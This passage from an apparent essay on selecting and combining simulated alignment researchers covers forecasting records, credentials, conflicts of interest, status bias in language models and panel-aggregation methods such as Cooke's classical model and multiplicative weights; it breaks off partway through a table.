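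Huang tested this explanation by changing the rules. When agents consulted nobody until the 51st toss, their beliefs became much more accurate once they started consulting. When half of the agents chose whom to consult at random, accuracy improved only modestly, because those agents often consulted poor performers. Both changes also made the most-consulted agents more likely to be the accurate ones, though less likely than when nobody copied anyone.

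The harm depends on agents starting to copy early and concentrating on a few leaders, and on how flexible they are. Huang discusses a similar model by Bruner and Holman with a much better result, in which the reliable agents end up gathering evidence and the unreliable ones learn to consult them. The agents in that model learn slowly whom to trust, see only the results of the agents they consult, and can change how many they consult. She thinks real science probably lies between the two models.

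Alignment researchers read one another's work, so an early success could give one of them more followers than the evidence justifies. Huang's model can't show whether this has happened. The model applies more directly to a group of simulated researchers who see a scoreboard and adopt the leader's conclusions after every experiment. An operator could reduce the risk by making them wait before adopting those conclusions, or by recording each one's predictions before it reads anyone else's. A selector can do the same with real researchers. If five of them made the same correct forecast after reading a sixth, their records are weak evidence of their own judgement.

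### What a usable record would need

Claims in a track record need to be dated and written down before the outcome is known. In a review on Planned Obsolescence of her forecasts for 2025, Cotra found that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores and much too pessimistic about revenue. She felt that she had made the opposite mistakes in earlier years, but it was hard to say because she hadn't registered clear predictions then. If she can't reconstruct her own record, a selector is unlikely to do better from old blog posts and podcasts.

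Dated claims are also harder to cherry-pick. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* collects past predictions by Yudkowsky, partly out of concern that newcomers defer too much to well-known figures. The post labels its examples cherry-picked. They may all be fair criticisms, but a list like this can't show how often he was right. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* comes closer to a full record. The organisation wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, and put all of the scenario's quantitative predictions for 2025 in a public spreadsheet, including the misses. One miss was a predicted score of 85% by mid-2025 on a programming benchmark where the best model reached 74.5%.

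Forecasters also have to agree in advance on what will count. Yudkowsky had at one point talked about whether the ability to win gold would exist by the end of 2025, while Christiano meant an AI built before the contest. Christiano had to explain the difference on the Manifold prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, whose rules let either man settle the question by acknowledging that an AI had succeeded. Other questions stop applying before they can be resolved. The 2025 survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework that April, so Epoch AI couldn't score the answers.

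Finally, the forecasting questions have to be relevant to the decision, and questions about short-run AI progress often aren't. Cotra came third out of 421 in the survey, and according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, three of its staff came 10th, 16th and 41st. These are good results, but they cover about ten questions in a single year, none of them about which safety method would work. Even when researchers agree about benchmarks, they can disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who expects human-level AI to take decades. They disagree crucially about how much we can infer from benchmark scores about progress towards it.

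Questions about catastrophe are closer to what divides alignment researchers, but they rarely produce useful evidence in time. Cotra gave a 0.5% chance to an unrecoverable loss of control over AI by the end of 2026. Suppose a rival had given 5%. If the loss of control doesn't happen, the likelihood ratio will be 99.5 / 95, or about 1.05, in Cotra's favor, which moves even odds to 51%. If it does happen, the evidence will come too late to help anyone choose.

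A selector could learn more from questions about ordinary research. She could ask Leike and Soares whether a method that stops a model from deceiving its users will still work on that model's successor, or whether an interpretability tool will find a flaw that another team has planted. If one researcher's probabilities are correct and he gives 70% to each event where the other gives 50%, she would need about 36 independent questions, on average, for the evidence to favour him by 20 to 1. The simulated versions should answer the same questions, because the real researchers' records apply to them only if they reproduce the researchers' judgement. Thousands of fast copies could make their predictions in an afternoon, but the selector would still have to wait for others to build and test the next model.

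## What do credentials, reputation and employment show?

A selector who can't wait years for forecasts to resolve will probably look at things she can check today, such as where the researchers studied, what they have published, who employs them and what their colleagues think of them. Guerrero writes in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts* that modern societies rely heavily on marks like these to tell experts from non-experts. He thinks they can sometimes also show which of two experts is better, but mainly when one has obviously better credentials. Leike and Soares both clearly count as alignment researchers, so the selector needs help with the harder question of which of them is the better expert.

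### What each credential rewards

A doctorate in machine learning is good evidence that someone can design and analyse an experiment. It is weaker evidence that they can reason well about speculative arguments, which their examiners probably never had to assess. Requiring a doctorate would also exclude some of the field's best-known figures. Yudkowsky didn't attend high school or college, and Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability, has no university degree.

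Peer reviewers usually have a few hours to judge whether a paper is new, clear and sound. This favours work they can check in that time, such as an experiment on a familiar benchmark, over a long conceptual argument. Peer review also misses any work that a company keeps confidential. A selector who counts peer-reviewed papers has to know which journals have serious reviewers. Guerrero notes that some industries have set up "peer-reviewed" journals to support the conclusions they prefer.

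Citation counts tend to be higher for older work, large subfields and widely used tools. A popular test for deception might get hundreds of citations, while a convincing argument that a line of research can't work might get very few, because the people it convinces stop writing about the subject.

On LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, readers vote on posts, and the votes of users with high scores count for more. People without degrees or academic jobs can become known this way. Users earn high scores by frequently writing readable posts that established users find persuasive, so someone who rejects the community's basic assumptions may score badly for equally good work. Scores are not useful for judging researchers who rarely post.

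AI companies hire people who are able to do the work and willing to do it there. Suppose 100 equally able researchers are split evenly between optimists and pessimists about alignment, and 30 of the optimists but only five of the pessimists would work for a company that builds advanced AI. If the companies hire everyone who is willing, 30 of their 35 researchers, or 86%, will be optimists. Someone choosing researchers to simulate who treats such a job as a credential would then favour optimists without comparing any arguments. An organisation that campaigns against building advanced AI would have a staff skewed towards pessimists for the same reason.

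Peers' opinions could capture what the other signals miss, such as good advice given in private. But peers also read CVs and count citations, so their opinions may largely repeat those signals. Someone with a famous supervisor may, as a result, get a good job, publish with well-known co-authors and earn colleagues' respect. The selector would see four credentials, but the last three might add little information to the first.

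### Status and accuracy in other fields

Nobody seems to have tested whether well-regarded alignment researchers are more often right, but psychologists, economists and risk analysts have tested experts in other fields. *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) reports on six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 experts in fields such as medicine, ecology and biosecurity. The participants briefly described their training and experience, then privately rated everyone in the room, including themselves, from 0 to 10 on how well each person would do on test questions about their subject. They answered between five and ten questions, discussed their answers and answered again.

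The participants largely agreed about who the experts were. In each workshop, people's ratings of themselves correlated with their peers' ratings of them at between 0.68 and 0.94, even when most participants were strangers who had heard each other speak for about a minute. In all six workshops, people with more years of experience received higher ratings.

But the ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. No correlation between ratings and accuracy was statistically significant, before or after the discussion. Burgman and colleagues conclude that the only way to identify accurate experts is to test them.

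Given these results, esteem may still be some guide to accuracy. Nine of the 12 correlations favoured the more highly rated experts, and the average correlation, weighted by workshop size, was about 0.18 in the same direction in both rounds. With 20 people, a correlation has to reach 0.444 to be significant, and one workshop of 20 reached 0.441. A handful of questions also measures accuracy only roughly, which tends to make any real correlation look weaker.

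If esteem and accuracy both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of r, the chance that the better-regarded of two experts is also the more accurate one is:

1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

With a correlation of 0.18, the better-regarded of two experts would be the right choice about 56% of the time, slightly better than a coin toss.

The workshop questions had known answers, whereas an operator wants a simulated researcher to judge experiments that nobody has run. *Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2016) comes closer to that. Nearly 10,000 online workers did a simple task under 18 conditions, such as various payments or comparisons with their peers. DellaVigna and Pope told 208 academics the results for three conditions and asked them to predict how much effort the workers had made in the other 15.

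Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors, and academics with more citations did slightly worse. Having written a paper on the topic didn't help. PhD students were at least as accurate as the academics. The academics had expected highly cited colleagues to do better, so they would have given a selector bad advice about whom to trust.

The academics did predict the size of the effects better than undergraduates, business students and online workers. But all these groups were about equally good at ranking the conditions from least to most effective, which is what an operator needs to do when deciding which of 15 experiments to run first. People who predicted one condition well also tended to predict the others well, though this was less true of the academics. A selector may therefore learn something from even a short test that isn't on a CV.

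These forecasts were about human motivation, which everyone has some experience of. Most undergraduates know far less about whether a training method will stop a model from lying, so technical credentials should count for more on that question, at least for excluding people without the necessary background. Among people who have it, the study gives little reason to prefer a professor to a recent graduate.

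The best-known evidence on fame comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent two decades collecting experts' predictions about politics and economics. The experts typically rated how likely each of three outcomes was, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election (Collins, *Expert Political Judgment*). *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) reports that about 280 experts made some 28,000 predictions. The average expert was only slightly more accurate than random guessing, and slightly less accurate than a simple rule that predicted more of the same.

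Qualifications and access to classified information didn't distinguish the better forecasters from the worse ones, but styles of thinking did. Tetlock calls people who apply one big idea to everything hedgehogs, and people who combine many ideas and readily admit doubt foxes. In *The problem with punditry*, he writes that hedgehogs made more mistakes than foxes but got more hits on Google. He blames the media, which reward confident and dramatic claims. *The Limits of Expertise*, on the blog The Scholar's Stage, quotes him as saying that "experts in demand" were more overconfident than their obscure colleagues.

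The economist Bryan Caplan replied on Econlib (2005) that Tetlock had deliberately asked difficult and controversial questions and left out those that experts would consider too easy. He took the results to show that experts are overconfident about disputed matters, not that they are wrong about the settled core of their fields. This is a good defence of economists, but it doesn't help a selector much. She has to choose between Leike and Soares because they disagree, so most of her questions will be the kind Tetlock's experts answered badly.

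Tetlock found that pessimists and optimists were both overconfident, so his results are a poor reason to side for or against a pessimist like Soares. The pessimists in his study gave an average probability of 70% to bleak ten-year scenarios that came true only 12% of the time, and the optimists gave 65% to rosy scenarios that came true 15% of the time. These figures are a reason to distrust very confident forecasts about politics and markets, and perhaps about AI, whether optimistic or pessimistic.

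Since famous and prolific researchers are also the easiest to simulate, the most faithful simulations may include a disproportionate number of hedgehogs. A selector could look for foxes instead, but she should judge researchers by their own writing rather than by the simulations, because the assistant's training could make a simulated hedgehog sound like a fox.

### Researchers with a stake in the answer

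An alignment researcher at an AI company may own shares in it, and will usually want to keep the job. Someone at a non-profit depends on donors, who may fund it because they share its worries. Researchers also have reputations to protect. Leike and Soares have both taken public positions on automating alignment research, so either would find it embarrassing to change his mind. None of this shows that researchers are insincere, but a selector can't assume their interests never affect what they say.

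Guerrero discusses situations like this, where an expert knows much more than the listener and may have reasons to mislead. The usual remedy is to disclose conflicts of interest. He considers this necessary but far from sufficient, because nearly all experts have interests if we count prestige, influence and the wish to make a name. Knowing that every candidate has something to gain does little to help a selector choose one. Even if she learns that one has more to gain than another, she still doesn't know how much that has affected what either of them says.

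Agreement among experts can help, but Guerrero points out that it does little to rule out bias when they all have the same incentives. Ten employees of one company who call its model safe provide much less evidence than ten people with different employers and funders who say the same. If a company researcher and a longstanding critic of the company agree about a danger, shared interests are unlikely to be the reason.

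People inside the companies also know things that outsiders don't. They can study models before release, see which training runs failed and read results that the company will never publish. A selector who ignored them to avoid bias would lose all of this. How much their word is worth depends on what they say as well as on what they know. Suppose an insider would call a safe model safe 95% of the time, but would also call a dangerous one safe 60% of the time, because the company wants to sell it. When the insider says a model is safe, the likelihood ratio is:

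0.95 / 0.60 ≈ 1.6

When the insider says it is dangerous, the ratio in favour of danger is:

0.40 / 0.05 = 8

An impartial outsider who has less information and is right 65% of the time in both cases gives a ratio of 0.65 / 0.35, or about 1.9, for either a reassurance or a warning. With these invented numbers, the insider's reassurance is slightly weaker evidence than the outsider's, but the insider's warning is much stronger. By the same reasoning, if a campaigner usually calls models dangerous, their statement that a model is safe is stronger evidence than their warning.

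Inside knowledge doesn't settle how hard alignment is, though, since Leike and Hubinger disagree about that despite working at the same company.

Simulation makes an employee's inside knowledge less valuable. The model learns mainly from what the employee has published, often after the employer approved it, so the simulation may reproduce the bias in those publications without having the company's confidential information. An operator with access to confidential results can add them to the prompt, but could give the same documents to a simulated outsider. A simulated Soares, for example, could comment on experiments that no company would show the real Soares. Years of working with large models probably also teach insiders things that nobody has written down, but a simulation can't easily reproduce that knowledge.

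The selector can also look for signs of honesty that she can judge without settling the scientific question. Guerrero's examples include whether experts misrepresent their opponents, hide results that contradict their own views, or keep repeating a claim without answering its critics. Karnofsky let Soares review his whole summary of their disagreement before publishing it, which is evidence that both men are sincere, though sincere people can still be wrong.

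### Language models defer to status too

Experiments suggest that an operator would not reduce the influence of prestige by asking a language model, rather than a person, to choose the researchers or judge a debate between them. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, gave 11 open-weight models multiple-choice questions on mathematics, law and medicine. They added one line to each question saying that a person of a given rank favoured a certain answer, without giving an argument. There were four ranks, which in medicine ran from a first-year student to a board-certified physician.

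The models generally gave more weight to people of higher rank, whether those people were right or wrong. On one set of medical questions, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 was right 54.3% of the time without an endorsement. Its accuracy fell to 52.4% when a first-year student endorsed a wrong answer. When a physician did, its accuracy fell to 18.7% and the model became more confident. A physician's endorsement of the right answer raised its accuracy to 92.4%. Models trained to reason at length were about as susceptible as the others.

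Qwen-2.5-14B, one of a few models that seemed to resist endorsements of wrong answers, was mostly unstable rather than consistent in giving well-founded answers. It scored 11 percentage points higher on mathematics when a professor endorsed a wrong answer than when nobody endorsed anything, but its score without an endorsement was only 29.5%, and adding the endorsement changed 65% of its answers.

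Following a physician is often sensible for someone with no other information, so Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, gave models an excerpt meant to settle the question. Five models answered 1,989 yes-or-no questions from medicine, science and law. Each model then reconsidered its answer under three separate conditions: after a neutral request to reflect, after being told that another assistant disagreed, and after being told that an assistant specialised in the subject disagreed. The disagreeing assistant gave no reasons.

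Changing an answer is useful if it was wrong, but a model that is usually right has many more correct answers to lose. If a is the share of its first answers that are correct, b the share of wrong answers it changes, and h the share of correct answers it changes, its accuracy changes by:

(1 − a)b − ah

If a model gets 90 of 100 questions right, then fixes half of its wrong answers and changes a tenth of its correct ones, it gains five correct answers and loses nine. To break even, it would have to fix wrong answers at nine times the rate at which it changes correct ones.

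None of the five models was selective enough about when to change its answer. After the specialist disagreed, their accuracy fell by 1.9 to 16.1 percentage points, and 70.1% of all the changes were from a correct answer to a wrong one. GPT-4o-mini gave up 16.9% of its correct answers when a specialist disagreed and 10.0% when the other assistant was anonymous. But Gemini 2.0 Flash changed its answers less often for the specialist than for the anonymous assistant, and was more accurate as a result.

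Tang and Lin also tested four newer models on 250 questions. Claude Opus 4.8 hardly changed any answers and was the only model in the study whose accuracy didn't fall. GPT-5.6-terra changed its answer 6.8 percentage points more often when the disagreement came from a specialist. In another test, the specialist and the anonymous assistant gave the same short argument, and the four newer models together were still 2.0 points more likely to side against their original answer when it came from the specialist. Telling models to change an answer only if the excerpt supported the change roughly halved the harmful changes in three of the older models, but it helped less when the other assistant offered an argument.

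These experiments used short questions with known answers, and none of the experts was a named alignment researcher. A model comparing Leike with Soares has no excerpt that settles the matter, so status might influence it even more. The operator can test for this by showing the model the same two arguments twice, with the names swapped the second time. A model that judges the arguments on their merits should prefer the same one both times. If the model instead prefers whichever argument has Leike's name on it, the name decided the result.

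Removing the names may not be enough to prevent this, because some models can recognise a well-known writer from a single text. Style may matter even when the model doesn't recognise the writer. Mammen and colleagues compared a model's internal activity when it read answers in a professor's style and in a high-school student's style. By subtracting the difference, they could make the model less deferential to people with impressive titles, even though the answers contained no titles. An operator who wants a model to judge only the reasoning should therefore have someone rewrite both arguments in the same plain style, and ask the two researchers to confirm that nothing important has changed.

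## Should one simulate one researcher, several, or a mixture?

A selector who can't tell whether Leike or Soares is the better judge could simulate both, along with several of their colleagues, and combine the results. She could also let the simulations argue with each other, or give each one its own project.

| Option | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The single best researcher | A reliable way to find the best | Every copy repeats that person's mistakes |
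| An equal panel, with one member from each school of thought | An accepted list of schools | Weak members count as much as strong ones, and the list affects the result |
| A weighted panel | Scored questions similar to the ones at issue | The weights reflect luck or an irrelevant skill |
| A debate among simulations | Members who really differ, and someone who can follow the arguments | Members settle on a compromise |
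| Separate projects in parallel | Enough resources, and a way to recognise success | The projects share a flaw, or nobody can tell which one worked |

### Estimates and plans

An estimate is a number, such as the probability that a method for preventing deception will still work on the next model. If one researcher says 70% and another says 20%, the average is 45%. An operator can use that figure even though neither researcher would have given it.

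Research plans often have no useful midpoint. One researcher might want to train a model against an interpretability tool until the tool detects no problems. Another might want to keep the tool out of training so that it remains a trustworthy check. Using the tool in half of the training could make it unreliable as a check and still leave some of the bad behaviour. Budgets are an exception, because an operator can give one plan 60% of the money and another 40%.

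Voting on each step of a plan can also produce a decision that most of the panel opposes. Imagine three simulated researchers who agree that a company should release a model only if its safety training worked and its tests would have caught a failure. The first believes both. The second believes only that the training worked, and the third believes only that the tests are good. Each condition gets two votes out of three, so a panel that votes on the conditions will release the model, even though two of the three researchers would vote against the release itself. Both procedures sound fair, and the operator has to pick one before seeing the votes.

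Combining estimates about whole plans is safer. Each panel member can estimate how likely each plan is to succeed, and the operator can average those estimates and carry out the plan with the highest average as its author designed it.

### Averaging a few good judges

Averaging two researchers' predictions helps when one is too high and the other is too low. If a new method will score 60 on a test and the researchers predict 50 and 75, they are wrong by 10 and 15 points, but their average, 62.5, is wrong by 2.5. If they had predicted 70 and 75, their average would have been wrong by 12.5 points, midway between their individual errors. The error of the average is therefore never larger than the mean of the two individual errors.

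Many people don't expect the average of several predictions to be more accurate than the average predictor. In *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, a draft of an article they published later, Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012) asked 96 adults about a committee of five that predicts attendance at film screenings. The members' predictions are wrong by an average of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 people. When asked how wrong the committee's average prediction would be, 67 of the 96 answered 30, which is the average of the members' errors.

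Mannes and colleagues then compared three strategies on about 31,700 laboratory estimates of quantities such as prices and distances, and about 28,000 forecasts by professional economists. The first strategy follows whoever has the best record so far, the second averages everyone's answers, and the third averages the answers of a small crowd of people with the best records. The percentages below show how much smaller each strategy's error was than the average judge's. The small-crowd figures are averages over crowds of two to ten.

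| Strategy | Laboratory estimates | Economic forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Best individual so far | 25% | 10% |
| Average of everyone | 37% | 21% |
| Small crowd | 42% | 24% |

Small crowds clearly beat the best individual on both kinds of question. Their small lead over the average of everyone could be due to chance, though crowds of some sizes did significantly better than that average. One reason the best individual does badly is that past success is partly luck. The economist Sung Won Sohn had the best record on a panel of about 50 for the second half of 2005. His growth and inflation forecasts for the next six months ranked 34th and 32nd.

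A small crowd also depends less on the selector's skill, because she only has to find some of the better judges. Even if her ranking is useless, she gets most of the benefit of averaging from the first three to five people. *The wisdom of select crowds* (2014) also finds that an average often beats the person who seems most knowledgeable. It recommends crowds of five, based on simulations and 90 existing data sets.

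People tend to choose too few experts. In another of the draft's experiments, students saw the past errors of 11 economists, chose whose forecasts to use, and earned more if those forecasts were accurate. Students who had to choose between one economist and the average of all 11 chose one economist 80% of the time. When students could pick any group, they most often chose two economists. Averaging the six with the best recent records would have given the smallest errors.

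For questions with a few possible answers, such as which diagnosis fits a patient, the panel can vote. According to *The wisdom of (smaller) crowds* (2016), a news article about work by Mirta Galesic and her colleagues, groups of about five to seven are likely to outperform larger ones on such questions. A larger group can do worse when some questions are misleading. Suppose each member is right 90% of the time on half of the questions, which are easy, but only 40% of the time on the other half, which are misleading. If the members' errors are independent, a majority of five will be right on about 65% of the questions overall, and a majority of 25 on about 58%. The larger group gains almost nothing on the easy questions, which the five already get right, and is wrong more often on the misleading ones.

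None of these judges was an alignment researcher, and most of the questions were much easier to score than an operator's would be. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did include questions about AI, and its median forecast also beat individual forecasts. This is a fairly good case for using a panel of about five simulated researchers, rather than a single favourite, to make estimates about alignment, provided the five make different mistakes.

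### Weighting experts by their scores

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, developed the classical model, which gives better judges more influence. Each expert answers the client's questions, plus about ten calibration questions from the same field whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each quantity, the experts usually give a low value they think it has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value, and a high value they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

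The organisers then compute two scores. Statistical accuracy is, roughly, the probability of seeing errors as bad as the expert's if the expert's stated uncertainty were right. For example, if seven of ten true values fall outside someone's 90% ranges, the probability of at least that many misses is about nine in a million. The other score, informativeness, is higher for narrower ranges, so an expert can't do well just by giving enormous ones. The weight is the product of the two scores, and anyone whose statistical accuracy falls below a cutoff gets a weight of zero:

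weight ∝ statistical accuracy × informativeness

An expert with scores of 0.4 and 1 would get the same weight as one with scores of 0.2 and 2. Very confident experts whose ranges usually miss the true value get almost no weight. This matters because *Expert Elicitation*, an article on the method, reports that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate.

To test the method fairly, researchers have to set the weights on some calibration questions and score the panel on others. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, did this for the same 33 studies, and the weighted panel beat an equally weighted one in 26. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the comparison to 49 studies, and the weighted panel won in 42. They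 also shuffled the answers among the members of each panel and found that luck almost certainly couldn't explain the gaps between good and bad experts.

However, the advantage comes from narrower ranges, not better statistical accuracy. On new questions, the weighted panels in the 49 studies had an average statistical accuracy of 0.43, against 0.54 for equally weighted panels. Some earlier tests also found less benefit. Robert Clemen left out one question at a time, set the weights using the rest, and tested the panel on the missing question. Weighting did better than equal weights in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but not when they extended the test to 40. Colson and Cooke reply that leaving out one question at a time is biased against weighting, because experts who did badly on the missing question get more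 weight when the panel has to answer it. They may be right, although Cooke is defending his own method.

How the operator combines the answers can matter more than the weights. In Cooke and colleagues' data, averaging the experts' middle values gave errors 1.65 times as large as the weighted panel's, while combining their full ranges of uncertainty with equal weights gave errors about 1.13 times as large. An operator could therefore get much of the benefit without scoring anyone, by asking for ranges and combining them with equal weights.

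The proper way to combine researchers' forecast ranges is to average their probabilities, not the endpoints of the ranges. One researcher might expect a safety method to fail within one generation of models, and another might expect it to fail after ten or eleven. Averaging the endpoints gives a range of five to six generations, which both researchers consider very unlikely. Averaging the probabilities keeps both forecasts, so the operator can see that the panel is split.

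To weight a panel of alignment researchers, the organisers would need calibration questions like the ones the panel is meant to answer. They could use unpublished experiments, asking how often a monitoring system caught a planted fault or how much a training method reduced lying. The answers would measure judgement about current models but might be a poor guide to judgement about superintelligence, just as short-run accuracy in the tournament was a poor guide to beliefs about long-run risk. Prestige isn't a good replacement for the scores. In *On the performance of social network and likelihood-based expert weighting schemes*, Cooke, ElSaadany and Huang conclude that weights based on experts' social networks are no alternative to weights based on performance.

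Even an accurate score for each expert can miss how much that expert adds to a group. *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* measures each judge's contribution to the crowd's performance, and tests the measure on 1,233 people forecasting almost 200 events. A researcher who is often wrong, but in the opposite direction from everyone else, could improve a panel more than a slightly better researcher who repeats the others' mistakes.

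### Learning the weights as answers arrive

Cooke's method sets the weights before the panel starts work. If the operator will ask many questions and learn the correct answers along the way, they can instead start with equal weights and adjust them after each answer. The multiplicative weights algorithm does this and guarantees a limit on how much worse the panel can do than its best member.

Each of N researchers starts with a weight of 1. On each question, they give their predictions, and the operator uses the weighted average. When the answer arrives, each researcher receives a loss between 0 (perfect) and 1 (as wrong as possible). The operator multiplies each weight by a number that shrinks as the loss grows, then moves on to the next question:

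new weight = old weight × e^(−η × loss)

The learning rate η (eta) controls how quickly researchers lose influence. For a panel of N researchers that will answer T questions, a good choice is √(8 ln N / T), where ln is the natural logarithm. With eight researchers and 200 questions, η is about 0.29, so a researcher who is completely wrong on one question loses about a quarter of their weight.

For instance, four of the eight researchers might give a method an 80% chance of working while the other four give it 30%. The panel's first forecast is 55%. If the method works, the first four each have a loss of 0.2 and the other four each have a loss of 0.7. The first four then hold 54% of the total weight, and if the same thing happens on nine more questions, they will hold 81%.

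The panel's total loss exceeds that of its best member by at most:

(ln N) / η + ηT / 8

The first term is the cost of learning slowly, because a low η leaves bad advisers with influence for a long time. The second is the cost of overreacting to individual results. The recommended η makes the two equal, which gives a maximum excess loss of:

√((T/2) ln N) = √(100 × 2.079) ≈ 14.4

If the best of the eight researchers has a total loss of 40 over the 200 questions, the panel's total loss will be at most 54.4. This guarantee holds even if nobody knows in advance who the best researcher is, the researchers copy one another, or an opponent picks the questions. But it is relative to the best researcher, so if all eight are badly wrong, the panel may be too.

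The guarantee is much weaker when there are few questions. The maximum excess is about 0.07 per question over 200 questions, but about 0.32 over ten. For a single question, the formula gives 1.02, which is no guarantee at all because nobody can lose more than 1 on one question. The researchers still have their starting weights at that point, and if the correct answer is never learned, the weights never change. Soares and Karnofsky's disagreement about whether training an AI to do alignment research makes it dangerous may be a question of this kind.

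An operator could learn the weights on everyday questions and use them for the big question. But the algorithm's guarantee covers only the questions it scores, so it doesn't show whether this is sensible. The algorithm also requires a loss for every researcher, including those whose advice the operator didn't take. That is easy for forecasts, since they can all be scored against the same outcome. To score research plans, the operator would have to carry out every one.

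### How much is agreement worth?

If seven of eight simulated researchers agree, how strongly their agreement supports their answer depends on how they reached it. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Even if the guru is usually right, and his followers are therefore right just as often, it would be a mistake to count their beliefs as additional evidence.

He shows this with likelihood ratios. Let H be the claim in question, and say that a first expert accepts it 80% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false. That expert's support favours H by 4 to 1. When a second expert agrees, the ratio for the two together is:

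4 × (probability the second agrees with the first if H is true / probability the second agrees with the first if H is false)

A follower who always agrees with the first expert does so whether or not H is true, so the ratio stays at 4. The same holds if the second expert agrees 90% of the time in both cases. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. If the second expert checks the reasoning, and so agrees 90% of the time when H is true but only 60% when it is false, the ratio rises to 6. A completely independent expert who is as good as the first would raise it to 16.

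In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2007) argues against the principle behind Goldman's argument, which is that agreement without independence adds nothing. He thinks the principle is not true in general, that its formal proof relies on an illegitimate assumption, and that the examples are unconvincing. He agrees with Goldman's warning against simply counting the experts on each side in many cases, but gives a qualified defence of doing so.

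Lackey has argued for a similar conclusion, and Barnett's *Belief Dependence* explains her argument with an example. A student who can't solve a logic problem on an exam sees that Anna gave one answer and Beth another, and that Chad copied Beth. If Chad checked Beth's reasoning first, his agreement is some evidence that her answer is right. If he considered only whether Beth is good at logic, his decision to copy her is still evidence that she is. Someone who copies selectively can therefore add information. This is compatible with Goldman's formula, because a selective copier is less likely to agree when the answer is wrong.

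Barnett still thinks some agreement should count only once. In his example, Dawn judges the sex of chickens by how they move their heads, and millions of other people judge it by how they strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. If Dawn says a chicken is female and the millions say it is male, an onlooker has no reason to side with the millions, because each of them was certain to give the same answer as the rest. Barnett's rule is that when people were certain to agree, their shared opinion should count no more than one person's.

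A panel of simulated researchers could amount to one opinion repeated several times. If the operator knows that a model will recommend more evaluations whichever name is in the prompt, hearing that recommendation eight times is no better than hearing it once. Lackey's point that someone can add evidence by checking another person's argument matters more in a debate. If a simulated Soares changes his mind after checking an argument from a simulated Leike, his agreement adds evidence only if he would have rejected a bad argument.

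Independence alone doesn't make a panel good. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, compares ten identical experts who decide separately to someone checking the same evidence ten times. He also disputes a supposed proof that agreement among more independent experts is always more reliable. Groups whose members depend on one another agree more often, but the extra agreement could be on truths, falsehoods or both. Wright thinks independence is useful because experts with different skills and background knowledge can find different faults in a claim. This is the best argument for drawing panel members from different schools of thought. A theorist, an interpretability researcher and someone who builds monitoring systems are more likely to notice different problems than three interpretability researchers are.

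It is less clear that each school should get equal weight. If three schools put the risk of a catastrophe at 5%, 20% and 80%, the average is 35%. If the selector counts the most pessimistic school as two, the average rises to about 46%, even though no one's estimate has changed. She can reduce this problem by reporting each school's estimate alongside the average.

### Eight researchers on one model

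For numerical estimates, there is a simple formula for how much the members' shared errors reduce the value of a panel. If n members are equally accurate and the average correlation between their errors is r, the effective number of independent members is:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula comes from comparing the variances of two averages. The average of m independent errors has 1/m times the variance of a single error. The average of n errors with pairwise correlation r has (1 + (n − 1)r) / n times the variance of a single error. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

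With eight members and a correlation r of 0.7 between their errors, the effective number is 8 / 5.9, or about 1.4. Adding more members hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, which is also about 1.4. Two researchers whose errors have a correlation of 0.4 would be worth slightly more than eight at 0.7.

The figure of 0.7 is only an illustration. Nobody seems to have measured the correlation for simulated alignment researchers, but there is reason to expect it to be high when they all run on one model. In He and colleagues' tutoring study, different personas on one model agreed with each other more than different models with the same persona did. The study measured agreement rather than correlated errors, but it suggests that panel members would share many mistakes. The operator could estimate the correlation by giving the panel numerical questions with known answers and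 comparing the members' errors. If the correlation is high, running some members on other developers' models might lower it, though those models may have learned from much of the same text.

The formula also doesn't account for bias that every member shares. If a developer's training makes all eight simulated researchers overestimate the developer's safety methods by ten percentage points, the average will be ten points too high, regardless of the panel's size. Comparing a few of the panel's answers with the real researchers' answers is a better way to check for shared bias than adding a ninth simulation.

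### Do groups of models use their best member?

Discussion could in principle do better than averaging, because a member who knows the answer can explain it to the others. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens in teams of four language models. Each model answered alone, then the team held four rounds of discussion, and a majority vote on the members' final answers decided the team's answer.

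In one task, a team imagines it has crash-landed on the Moon and ranks 15 items by how useful they are for survival. The researchers gave one member NASA's reasoning about the items. They measured a ranking's error by adding up how far each item was from its place in NASA's ranking. The informed member had an error of about 15 when working alone, but the teams had an error of about 25. It made no difference whether the others knew who the expert was.

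Teams in which all four members had NASA's reasoning had an error of about 16, so discussion itself wasn't the problem. The transcripts suggest that the teams with one expert compromised too much. For example, when the expert gave reasons for leaving a heating unit low on the list, another member proposed moving it part of the way up. Teams that compromised more had larger errors, and so did larger teams. An automated search for better instructions produced one telling members to copy the expert exactly. This reduced the error to 16.8, but the expert alone had an error of 13.6, so there was no reason to use a team.

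The results on standard benchmarks are more favourable to teams. For these tests, the researchers chose models of different abilities and gave none of them special information. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Benchmark | Best single model | Vote, no discussion | Debate | Team discussion | Team told whom to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
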